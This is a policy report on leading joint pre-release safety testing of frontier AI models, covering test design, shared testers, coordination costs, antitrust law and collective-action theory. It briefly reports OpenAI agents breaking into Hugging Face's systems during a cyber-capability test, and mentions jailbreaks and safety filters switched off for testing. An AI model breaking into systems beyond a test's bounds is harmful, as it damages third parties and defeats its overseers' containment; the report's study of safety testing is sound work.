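# Who leads joint safety testing of frontier AI models before release

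## What joint testing is and what a leader would do

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Before releasing a new model, they run pre-deployment tests to measure its dangerous capabilities, its behaviour and the strength of its safeguards. Each developer mostly decides for itself which tests to run, which outsiders to invite and what to do about the results. Joint testing is any arrangement in which two or more developers share part of this work, whether the tests, the testers, access to models, the results or the costs.

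Joint testing needs a leader to design the scheme, raise the money to start it, get competitors to agree and make sure the tests happen. Candidates include a developer acting on its own initiative, an industry-funded standards body, a government, a legislature that requires testing, and a neutral third party.

### How a test before release works

Evaluators typically give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, others test for troublesome behaviour such as lying, and a few examine the developer's safety procedures.

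A virology test of GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model OpenAI released in June 2026, illustrates the steps. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on catastrophic biological risk, supplied the questions, which virologists with doctorates had written and reviewed. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. OpenAI reports in its system card, the document describing the model's tests and safeguards, that the 36 virologists SecureBio recruited for comparison averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its warning threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.5%.

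A model's rating depends on more than one score. OpenAI ran three more tests of laboratory know-how on the GPT-5.6 family. The models scored above the line on two, though OpenAI suspects that both tests have become too easy to tell strong models apart. On the third, in which models repair faulty laboratory protocols, the best model scored 43.5%, below the expert line of 54%. With three of the four results above the line, OpenAI rated the models "High" in biology and chemistry as a precaution. A model at that level could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. The models scored below the line on each of three harder tests for signs of "Critical", the level above "High".

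Under OpenAI's policy, the company can release a model rated "High" only after putting adequate safeguards in place, so the test informed a decision about which protections to ship with the model.

SecureBio also ran its own tests of the model before release. Developers usually invite outside testers to confirm their claims, add an independent method and supply expertise they lack, according to guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 for shared safety work. OpenAI switched off the filters that block hazardous biology questions and also provided a version of the model without the trained tendency to refuse. Otherwise, refusals would have hidden part of the model's knowledge. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* puts the virology score at about 54%, close to OpenAI's own figure, and adds results from longer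 tasks and from conversations between the model and SecureBio's biologists.

The report also says that SecureBio checked the safeguards after the release had begun and found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts. The best performers refuse more than 90%. By then OpenAI had chosen its safeguards and given a small group of partners access to the model. OpenAI says it limited access at the US government's request. SecureBio could publish its finding, but it was up to OpenAI to decide how to respond.

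Another developer might have drawn a different conclusion from the same scores, so sharing a test is a smaller step than agreeing on how to act on the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, compares the published safety policies of twelve companies. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and nine state conditions under which they would halt a release, but the thresholds differ. Microsoft's "High" level for biological and chemical weapons covers meaningful help to an expert working on a novel threat, or to a person of medium skill working on a known one, whereas OpenAI's starts at help to a novice working on a known threat.

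### Four forms of joint testing

The simplest form of joint testing is cross-testing, in which two developers test each other's models. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, called in September 2026 for a large version of it, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several leading Chinese companies would let rivals evaluate their models before release. Cross-testing uses testers who know such models well, but it requires a company to give a competitor access to an unreleased product.

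Developers can avoid that exposure by agreeing on a common set of tests that each runs on its own models. OpenAI has used an outsider's test this way, running SecureBio's virology questions in-house. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a more collective effort, in which the company works with industry partners on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, the techniques users employ to get a model past its safeguards.

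A weakness of this form of joint testing is that details can differ between runs. OpenAI describes a virology set of 350 questions, while SecureBio's report on the earlier GPT-5.5 describes one of 322. The scores for GPT-5.6 Sol were close, but a gap of a point or two could matter for a model near a threshold. Questions can also leak into training data once several companies hold them. SecureBio guards against this by keeping some questions entirely private, reporting only summary scores, and forbidding developers to train on its tests.

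A common tester is one organisation to which all the developers submit their models, so it can compare them. The government institutes CAISI in the United States and UK AISI in Britain do work of this kind, and SecureBio does it for biology. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it found that the model was only the second, after Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outscore every human expert on the virology test. But results from a common tester are not always comparable. Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions on SecureBio's test about dangerous human pathogens, though it scored higher than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. For a fair ranking, every developer would have to grant the same access, with the same protections switched off.

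In a pooled study, all the developers pay for one piece of research and share its results. This suits questions that apply to more than one model, such as whether novices perform better at the laboratory bench with an AI model's help. OpenAI acknowledges that further studies of that question might change its "High" rating. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes something similar, a common AI Assessment Fund. Frontier companies would pay into the fund, and the Frontier Model Forum would bring its founding members together to provide the first capital. The fund would support independent assessments generally, so the companies would share the costs but not necessarily every result.

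These forms can overlap. For example, a group of developers might agree on a set of tests, pay for them jointly and have a shared tester run them.

### Three kinds of leader and five tasks

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in treaties, where governments have to build an institution together and none can assume that the others will join. *Political leadership and regime formation* (Young, 1991) distinguishes three kinds of leadership in such bargaining. A structural leader gets others to agree by using power over them, such as law, money or market access. An entrepreneurial leader designs a joint scheme, brokers agreement on it and bears the early burden, in return for some benefit of its own. An intellectual leader supplies the ideas that the others use to understand the problem and its solution.

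Young wrote about relations between states, and his categories fit companies imperfectly. A legislature or regulator can have authority over a company, so structural leadership can work more directly than it usually does in diplomacy. His categories also describe sources of influence rather than the work a leader does. In joint testing, that work consists of five tasks, which can be used to compare the candidates.

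1. Propose a design. A scheme has to state which models it covers, which tests count, how much access the testers receive and what score calls for a response. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testing also needs channels for reporting failed checks, a duty to fix what the testers find and a clear division of responsibilities.

2. Pay the start-up cost. Somebody has to fund the question-writing, the comparison with human experts and the first staff before any developer has seen a benefit. Philanthropy has helped to fund independent assessments so far, but Tech Policy Press describes that support as unpredictable and insufficient.

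3. Broker agreement. Each developer would prefer terms that suit its own models, release dates and trade secrets. A broker has to find terms that enough of them will accept, and keep them in the scheme when a test goes badly for one of them.

4. Get the tests run. A signed agreement does not by itself give a tester a working model or enough time. For Astra, the model that followed GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days and SecureBio received four, NPR reports. AEF-1, a standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, puts the time often necessary at 20 business days or more.

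5. Make refusal costly. A developer that stays out saves time and money, and may still share in the public confidence that the others' tests create. Economists call such a party a free rider. The cost of refusing could come from a law, from customers or from public embarrassment, but without one a scheme depends on goodwill. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" over their evaluators.

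An intellectual leader may contribute only the design. Entrepreneurial leadership covers the design, early funding and brokering, while structural power most directly affects refusal. None of Young's three kinds of leadership guarantees the technical skill and secure facilities that testing requires, so a body could lead politically and still depend on another to run the tests.

Several bodies can share the five tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio designed the virology questions, OpenAI granted access and set the threshold, and the US government asked for a narrow first release. Young attributes much of the work of building institutions to the interplay between different types of leadership. But if each party assumes that another will handle funding or enforcement, a well-designed scheme can stall because nobody is responsible for the missing part.

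### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code, during a test of their cyber capabilities. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision.) OpenAI then paused some frontier training for two weeks and tightened the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. It held back one large training run until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place.

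The incident strengthened the case for outsiders to examine how developers handle their most capable models. It also showed that testing for dangerous capabilities can itself do harm if the people running the test fail to contain the model. Any shared tester would take on that risk. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra, and said it would recommend security controls to partners running the riskier evaluations.

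Developers then voiced more support for outside evaluation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the US House of Representatives that would require frontier developers to accept such evaluators. Musk's appeal for cross-testing came the same week.

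A new testing body was already under discussion. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports a hoped-for launch at the end of 2026 or in early 2027. Rubio-Licht, citing CNN, traces the talks to an essay that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published in July, before the alarm of September. The Hugging Face incident is therefore better understood as one of several reasons for the plan than as its origin.

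The plans compete because they assign the tasks differently. Embedded evaluators would work inside each developer, a standards body could set common tests for all developers, and the House proposal would add legal force. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products. Meta nevertheless joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA at the end of September in signing a voluntary White House document that commits each of them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator".

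## The costs of testing together, including antitrust risk

Developers that want to test together must settle terms, expose secrets, make time in their release schedules and take legal advice. They must do most of this before anyone knows whether the scheme will work. These burdens are coordination costs, meaning what it takes to reach and keep an agreement, beyond the price of the tests.

### Agreeing what counts as dangerous

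Developers look for somewhat different dangers. Eleven of the twelve company policies that METR compared in December 2025 cover biological or chemical weapons, but the policies differ on other risks. Google DeepMind also tracks harmful manipulation and misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Meta's policy covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Meta would therefore have to test for a danger its policy leaves out if a joint scheme included manipulation tests, and Google DeepMind would still have to run its own if the scheme omitted them.

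The companies' policies use different baselines even for the same danger. OpenAI considers how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind considers how much additional harm to expect at a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Anthropic's threshold, in the version METR compared, concerned significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree.

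A laboratory trial with novices could supply evidence for OpenAI's threshold, but Google DeepMind's also requires an estimate of how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage they would do. One trial could therefore serve both companies only if someone designed it for both from the start.

Developers would find it even harder to agree on a common pass mark. The policies of xAI and Magic, a small AI developer, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, while Microsoft prefers qualitative thresholds because it considers the science too young for fixed ones. Developers could therefore probably agree most easily on the tests and the form of the results, with each applying its own threshold.

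### Secrets, time and money

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Eleven of the twelve policies include measures to protect weights. Testers often don't need the weights, because they can send questions to a model that stays on the developer's own machines. But Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, notes that a competitor with access to an unreleased model might infer market-sensitive information from it. A rival could learn from the answers, for example, what the next product does well and roughly how close it is to sale.

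Developers have reason to worry about outsiders copying their work. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together in April 2026 against Chinese actors who replicated their proprietary work. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only publicly released models, so neither had to show the other an unreleased product.

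Testing time is scarce because a developer loses sales while a finished model waits. SecureBio had less than a working week with Astra. If each model took 20 business days, in line with the AEF-1 standard, one team could test twelve models in sequence in a year of about 250 business days. Ten developers that each released two models a year would need at least two such teams, and more if several models arrived in the same month. A shared tester would also need to know release dates in advance to plan its staffing, and those dates are among the facts competitors should be most careful about sharing.

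Joint testing requires spending on experts (such as SecureBio's virologists), permanent staff and computing. Tests of agents can be large. The cyber evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident involved roughly 1,200 agents, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Felstead suggests that developers pool computing for safety work, which would help smaller companies and make testing less likely to lose out to other work when computing is short.

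A tester that depends on its clients for money may also hesitate to fail them. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic pitched a draft bill to lawmakers in October 2026 that would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

### Handling hazardous findings

Testing can produce information that helps an attacker. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer high-risk biology prompts than the best models. That finding is useful to customers and governments, but a malicious user could also use it to choose which model to try. A working jailbreak is more dangerous, because anyone who has it can use it until the developer blocks it.

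Members of a joint scheme would have to decide who hears of a finding first, how long the others keep quiet and what the public eventually learns. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a procedure in 2023 in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and holds back related research. The other developers learn of the failure, pause similar work and keep their related research private until adequate safeguards are in place. A drawback is that every developer notified also learns that the capability is within reach.

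Tests can go wrong, as the Hugging Face incident showed. OpenAI was testing its own systems, so there was little doubt about who was responsible. If one company's tester had been running another company's model on a third company's computers, the three would have needed an agreement on who pays for the damage. Holland & Knight list deciding who is liable among the legal risks of agreements to slow development, and shared tests raise the same issue.

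### Counting the agreements

Much of this negotiation repeats itself if every developer deals separately with every other. The following example is illustrative and describes no actual scheme.

Suppose *n* developers want to test one another's models, and each pair needs its own agreement on access, secrecy and liability. Each developer has *n* − 1 partners, but multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice, so they need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreements. With a common tester, each developer signs one agreement, for a total of *n*, but someone must pay a cost *F* to set up the tester.

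If every agreement costs *k*, the pairwise scheme costs *kn*(*n* − 1)/2 and the common tester costs *kn* + *F*. The common tester is cheaper only when

*F* < *kn*(*n* − 3)/2.

| Developers | Pairwise agreements | Agreements with a common tester | The common tester is cheaper if its set-up cost is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 (no saving) |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 5*k* |
| 10 | 45 | 10 | 35*k* |

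If each agreement took 200 hours of lawyers' and engineers' time, five developers would spend 2,000 hours making agreements with one another, or 1,000 hours making them with a common tester. The common tester would therefore save time if it took less than 1,000 hours to set up. For ten developers, the limit would be 7,000 hours. Three developers would need three agreements either way, so the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would save time on agreements only if others joined.

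The formula assumes that all agreements cost the same, which is unlikely. A company would probably negotiate harder before showing a new model to a rival than to a neutral tester. If an agreement with a rival costs 2*k* and one with the tester costs *k*, three developers would spend 6*k* on agreements with each other or 3*k* on agreements with the tester, so a common tester is worthwhile if it costs less than 3*k* to set up.

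Other omitted factors favour doing without a tester. Not every pair of developers needs an agreement. If each developer tests only the next one in a ring, *n* agreements are enough and there is no *F*. All the developers could also sign a single contract. A permanent tester has running costs, although it spares its members from negotiating again with every release.

The formula also omits the quality of the tests and the danger of concentrating them. A common tester can compare models in ways that separate pairs cannot, but one security breach there could expose every member's unreleased model. The formula doesn't specify who pays *F* either, and a developer that contributes nothing may still benefit.

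### Why agreements between rivals draw suspicion

Every arrangement in that count, apart from one run wholly by a neutral tester, involves an agreement between competitors. Such agreements are suspect under US antitrust law because companies can do together what none of them could do alone, such as raise prices, hold back products or stop improving them. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains someone, so the Supreme Court has read the ban to cover only unreasonable restraints.

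The starting point is whether an agreement exists at all. A developer that delays its own model on its own judgement does not violate Section 1, even if its rivals then do the same. If they arranged it between them, a court usually applies one of two standards:

- Some agreements are illegal *per se*, which means that the court condemns them without examining their effects or hearing a justification. Price fixing, dividing up markets and restricting output usually fall into this class.
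- The court judges most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

Good intentions do not by themselves make an agreement lawful under either standard. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that it could bar its members from competitive bidding because price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. An expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) infers that the case arguably stops agencies from weighing safety gains against lost competition.

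Other lawyers think safety can count as a benefit to competition. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output. He relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which allows a limited restriction if a legitimate joint project needs it. His argument is stronger for a restriction that makes a shared test possible, such as a promise to keep another company's model secret, than for a general promise to develop models more slowly.

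The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce federal antitrust law, and state attorneys general and private parties can also sue. A private plaintiff who wins can normally collect three times the actual damage. A developer therefore cannot rely on the current administration's goodwill alone.

### Which parts of joint testing are risky

Sharing methods is among the forms of cooperation with lower antitrust risk. Felstead considers it unlikely that testing one another's models for weaknesses, exchanging incident reports or jointly building models for safety tests would raise serious antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, a legal analysis from October 2026, similarly places sharing information about malicious uses, model vulnerabilities and defensive techniques close to the technical exchanges that the agencies already accept in cybersecurity.

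Antitrust risk rises when a test reveals business plans. Sharing prices, product strategy or launch dates can help rivals coordinate even without a formal agreement, and a request to test an unreleased model may indirectly reveal its launch date. A neutral tester can limit this risk by collecting each developer's schedule separately and keeping it from the others.

Common standards carry a different risk, because those who write them may shape them to suit themselves. *The "Safety" Cartel*, published by aicentral, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model can pass it. A small developer might then face a test that is cheap for a company with a large safety team but expensive for everyone else. An open process and published criteria would reduce this risk but not remove it.

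A shared standard can also become a limit that companies agree not to exceed. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required, Clubic reports. The case arose under European law, but its facts are close to those of a joint testing scheme. For developers, agreeing on a minimum standard carries much less legal risk than agreeing not to exceed it.

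Agreements on release dates or pauses are among the riskiest under antitrust law, because a court could see them as restrictions on output. Felstead compares four versions of Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme to show how much the risk depends on the design.

1. Each developer decides for itself whether to pause, under public pressure but without a commitment. This raises little concern, because there is no agreement.

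2. The developers sign a contract to pause when any member's model fails. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would treat this as a restriction on output and condemn it *per se*.

3. Each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor and promises to pause if the auditor reports a failure, including a failure by another company's model. The separate contracts do not remove the problem, since one company's result still holds back another company's product. Independent testing against objective criteria would give the developers an argument for the rule of reason.

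4. A law or regulation requires the pause. Developers that comply do not violate antitrust law.

The third version shows that using a common tester gives companies only limited legal protection. If the auditor's report on one company obliges the others to stop, the arrangement begins to resemble a direct agreement among them, whereas an auditor that reports only on each client's own model does not coordinate anyone's releases.

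### What existing law protects

Congress has already reduced the antitrust risk for some joint research through the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA) of 1993, which covers joint ventures and organisations that develop standards. Its definition of a joint venture includes experiments, the testing of models and prototypes, and the exchange of research information. Felstead concludes that developers who jointly designed safety tests or exchanged technical benchmarks would probably qualify.

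The protection has three parts. Courts must apply the rule of reason to a covered venture and cannot condemn it *per se*. Participants that notify the Justice Department and the FTC can limit their liability to actual damages, instead of three times that amount. If they win, they may be able to recover their legal fees.

A venture with these protections can still lose an antitrust case under the rule of reason. The Act also excludes several activities from its definition of a joint venture, including exchanging information on costs, prices or marketing that the project does not reasonably need, dividing markets, and agreeing to restrict how a member markets or provides a product. The Act's rule-of-reason protection for joint ventures applies only to people making or carrying out a contract, so an informal understanding between safety teams might fall outside it.

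A contract under which five developers build a shared biology test and exchange the results fits the Act fairly well. Adding a clause that nobody may release a model until all five have passed would probably trigger the exclusion for restrictions on providing a product.

In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC published guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including "safety zones" for arrangements they would presume lawful. One zone covered partners with a combined market share of no more than 20%. Another covered research projects that faced at least three independent rivals. Felstead accepts that neither zone would likely help the leading AI developers, which are few and large.

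The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. According to aicentral, they opened an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), published that month, also describes the revision as in progress.

In 2014 the two agencies said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq treats the statement as a model for sharing AI vulnerabilities, but not for coordinating capabilities, output or release dates. Such guidance tells companies how the agencies intend to use their discretion. A court may find it persuasive, but it does not bind private plaintiffs.

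Developers can also ask the Justice Department about a specific plan through its business review procedure. A company describes what it proposes to do, and the department says how it may respond. The answer is more precise than general guidelines, but the company has to prepare the request and wait for the reply.

### Felstead's proposals and the response in 2026

Felstead wants clearer permission for safety work without a general exemption for AI companies. He offers four proposals as starting points for discussion, two for Congress and two for the agencies.

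The first is to amend the NCRPA so that it covers pauses in development for safety reasons. The process would have to be transparent, limited in time and open to review, and only defined triggers, such as a newly discovered dangerous capability, would justify a pause. This goes further than joint testing requires, but it would fill the largest gap in the Act.

Felstead's second proposal is an exemption for sharing information about frontier model risks. It would follow the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, under which companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. The Law Reform Institute drafted a bill along these lines in May 2025. It would protect exchanges of information or assistance meant to prevent, investigate or reduce a frontier model risk, but the agencies could still ask a court to stop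 anticompetitive conduct.

The agencies could act without Congress. Felstead proposes that they restore the collaboration guidelines with a safe harbour for AI safety research, or at least state that they would judge such research under the rule of reason. He also suggests that developers use the business review procedure. Both steps would be quicker than legislation, but a later administration could reverse them.

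Gold (2026) reported in September that senators had tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defense bill. By mid-October, Congress had not passed any federal AI law, according to CNA.

Regulators were mostly unenthusiastic. *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, in The Indian Express, reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He sees the combination as a barrier to new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to rules written by a few commercially aligned companies "behind an antitrust waiver".

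The Justice Department was more open to guidance. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust work, said in September that the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance for AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce questioned in November also opposed an exemption, and their most common view was that guidance would help. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

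### Does fear deter developers more than the law does?

In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), Felstead bases his case for reform more on how companies react to antitrust law than on what it forbids. He concedes that courts would probably uphold most safety collaboration, but a developer may still decide against a joint test because of the cost of an investigation, the publicity and the chance of losing. He suggests that this fear may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only public models in their 2025 exchange.

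In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to clarify which safety work rivals could do together. In April 2026, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said at a Semafor event that his team talked "every single day" about unlawful information-sharing and collaboration in AI. A cautious company lawyer could reasonably take that as a warning.

In September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California, seeking to represent paying customers nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that their case relies largely on public statements by the companies' leaders on 12 September, when Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown and the others responded favourably. The case shows that companies can face a claim before they have signed anything. But the plaintiffs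 object to an agreed slowdown and accept that each company may slow down on its own. A claim against a shared biology test would have to rest on different facts.

The companies' conduct suggests that legal uncertainty is not the main obstacle to joint testing. By mid-September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing AI safety for several weeks, and OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said he saw no need for a waiver to do so. Woodward offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern and said none had asked. A company held back mainly by legal uncertainty would have had good reason to accept the offer.

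Soon afterwards, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, as Koenig (2026) reported on 7 October in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The request concerned a coordinated slowdown of development, the part of the agenda with the greatest legal risk, so it is little evidence of whether the companies feared sharing tests.

The 2025 exchange is also weak evidence for Felstead's view, because protecting trade secrets would have led OpenAI and Anthropic to keep unreleased models from each other even if they had not feared antitrust enforcement. A better test would be whether developers let one another test unreleased models after the Justice Department has approved a specific plan. If they still refused, antitrust risk would look more like an additional reason than the decisive one.

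Fear of antitrust law may therefore deter some developers from joint testing, especially of unreleased models, while the law itself is the larger obstacle to agreements on pauses and release dates. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also sees more room for collective safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver implies.

Antitrust law still limits what joint testing can achieve when the industry leads it. A developer or an industry body can offer rivals a shared test at modest legal risk if each company remains free to decide what to do with its results, but a company can then release a model that did badly. If competitors agree among themselves on the consequences of a result, they move towards the kind of arrangement that Section 1 forbids. A government can set those consequences by law.

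## Theory and experiments on whether rivals need a leader

Antitrust law allows developers some sharing of tests, but it doesn't give any of them a reason to pay for it. Since the 1960s, economists and political scientists have studied why groups fail to provide things that every member wants, and whether a leader can fix this. The answer depends on how many members there are, how evenly they benefit and how much they know about one another.

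### Why groups fail to buy what their members want

*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) examines collective goods, which benefit everyone in a group whether or not they contributed. Joint testing is partly such a good, because if a shared test catches a model that would have caused a disaster, every developer avoids the public anger that would have followed, even those that took no part in the test.

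Suppose the good is worth *V* to the whole group and costs *C*, and one member receives a fraction *F* of the benefit. That member gains by paying for it alone only if *FV* is greater than *C*. In a group of a thousand equal members, the total benefit would have to be more than a thousand times the cost.

Olson calls a group "privileged" if at least one member meets this condition. That member has a reason to provide the good alone, so the group may need no organisation. An "intermediate" group has no such member, but it is small enough for people to notice who contributes. It may get the good, but only with some coordination. A "latent" group is so large that nobody notices if one member doesn't contribute, and people contribute only if they face a separate reward or penalty, which Olson calls a selective incentive.

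In a privileged group, the member who pays buys only as much as suits itself, which is usually less than would be best for the group. It also bears more than its share of the cost, which Olson calls the "exploitation" of the great by the small. Threatening to contribute less rarely helps, because the largest member would suffer most from carrying out the threat. A developer with a lot to lose from an industry scandal might therefore pay for tests that cover the risks of its own products and leave other risks to someone else.

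### An example with five developers

In a hypothetical example, five developers each value a shared testing body at 6, and founding it costs 20. The body is worth 30 to the group, a surplus of 10 over the cost. But no developer would found it alone, because a lone founder would have to pay 20 for a benefit of 6.

| Developers willing to pay | Cost to each | Gain to each payer | Gain to each holdout |
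|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 2 | (none) |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 6.67 | −0.67, so the scheme fails | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | −14, so the scheme fails | 0 |

The holdout gains 6 because the table assumes that the body cannot exclude it from the benefits. When four developers pay, each has a reason to stay because the scheme would collapse if it left. When all five pay, any one could leave and gain 6 instead of 2. The developers therefore agree that the body should exist, but each wants to be the one that doesn't pay for it. If two refuse to pay, the body will not exist.

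Suppose all five developers decide at the same moment without coordinating, each joins with probability *p*, and nobody pays if fewer than four join. A developer that joins gains 1 if exactly three others join and 2 if all four do, so its expected gain is 4*p*³(1 − *p*) + 2*p*⁴. A developer that stays out gains 6 only if all four others join, so its expected gain is 6*p*⁴. The two are equal when *p* is one half, so no developer can then do better by changing its odds. At least four developers join in 6 of the 32 equally likely outcomes, so they would reach a worthwhile bargain about 19% of the time.

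The developers could try to prevent this by agreeing to pay only if everyone pays. A developer that refused would then lose its gain of 2. But if one refused, the other four would still gain 1 each by going ahead, and the refuser knows this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes the same difficulty for any subgroup that can profitably provide a good by itself, since its members would harm their own interests if they withdrew to punish free riders.

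Excluding the holdout works better if the body can withhold enough of the benefits. It could reserve warnings about new jailbreaks, detailed results and a certificate for its members, but a holdout would still benefit from the public's confidence in AI. In the example, a holdout would prefer to join and pay 4 only if the exclusive benefits were worth more than 4 of the 6. If only half the value were exclusive, it would get 3 by staying out and 2 by joining.

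The outcome also changes if the benefits are unequal. If one developer valued the body at 22 and the other four at 2 each, the total would still be 30, but the first developer would found it alone for a net gain of 2. By Olson's condition, a developer in this example would found the body alone only if it received more than two thirds of the total benefit, and five equal developers would each receive one fifth.

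### What a leader adds and how it gets paid

In *Political Leadership and Collective Goods*, Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Young (1971) assume that leaders are as self-interested as anyone else and organise the supply of collective goods because they can profit from it.

Olson took up the idea in a 1971 appendix to his book. Members of a small group often delay agreement in the hope of better terms, and some threaten never to join, a threat they may then have to carry out to remain believable. A leader whom the others trust or fear, or who can tell when someone is bluffing, may find a deal that leaves them all better off, and may keep part of the gain for himself or herself. Olson adds that success is not certain and that some bargains are too difficult or expensive for anyone to attempt. In a large group, bargaining is not enough, and the leader has to invent selective incentives.

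In the example, the five developers could pay a leader at most the surplus of 10 without ending up worse off. If one developer holds out, the four that pay have only 4 left between them. The five would also compare the leader's fee with what they could expect to gain without a leader. If each decided independently, with even odds, whether to pay, their expected gains would total about 1.9, so a leader who guaranteed agreement would add about 8.1.

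The reward for leading need not be money. A developer might gain influence over the tests, which critics of an industry "safety cartel" fear. A non-profit might gain funding and standing, and a government might get safer products for its citizens. Rivals would probably accept some of these rewards more readily than others. A leader would have trouble keeping the group's trust if its reward were a test that its own model passes easily.

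Young, who co-wrote the 1971 book, argued in his later work on international institutions that bargaining itself creates obstacles. Governments make threats and publicly commit to positions to get a larger share, then find it hard to retreat. A skilled leader can propose terms that let them back down.

### The evidence against outside leaders

*A New Statecraft* (Moravcsik, 1999) is the most direct challenge to the idea that rivals need a leader. It examines whether Community officials influenced the outcomes of the five major negotiations over European Community treaties and policies from the 1950s to the 1990s. The officials had no vote, money or means of coercion in these negotiations, so they could lead only through ideas and information. Moravcsik found that they played a unique role in just one case, the Single European Act of the 1980s. In the other four, their efforts were generally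 late, redundant or futile, and sometimes counterproductive.

Moravcsik also argues that other researchers typically chose a successful negotiation with an energetic official and credited the official, without asking whether one of the governments could have done the same work. In his cases, governments usually could, since they had large staffs and long experience of negotiating with one another. He concludes that an outside entrepreneur matters only when the parties lack information or ideas they need for a good bargain and the outsider has better access to what they lack.

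The Single European Act met both conditions because of problems inside the member states. It combined many separate measures, such as removing customs formalities, harmonising industrial standards and opening up services. No single ministry had both the knowledge and the incentive to assemble the package, and the multinational companies that would benefit were poorly organised. European Commission officials put the proposals together and helped mobilise business support. Once national leaders saw what was at stake, they took over the bargaining, and President François Mitterrand of France visited each capital to remove obstacles.

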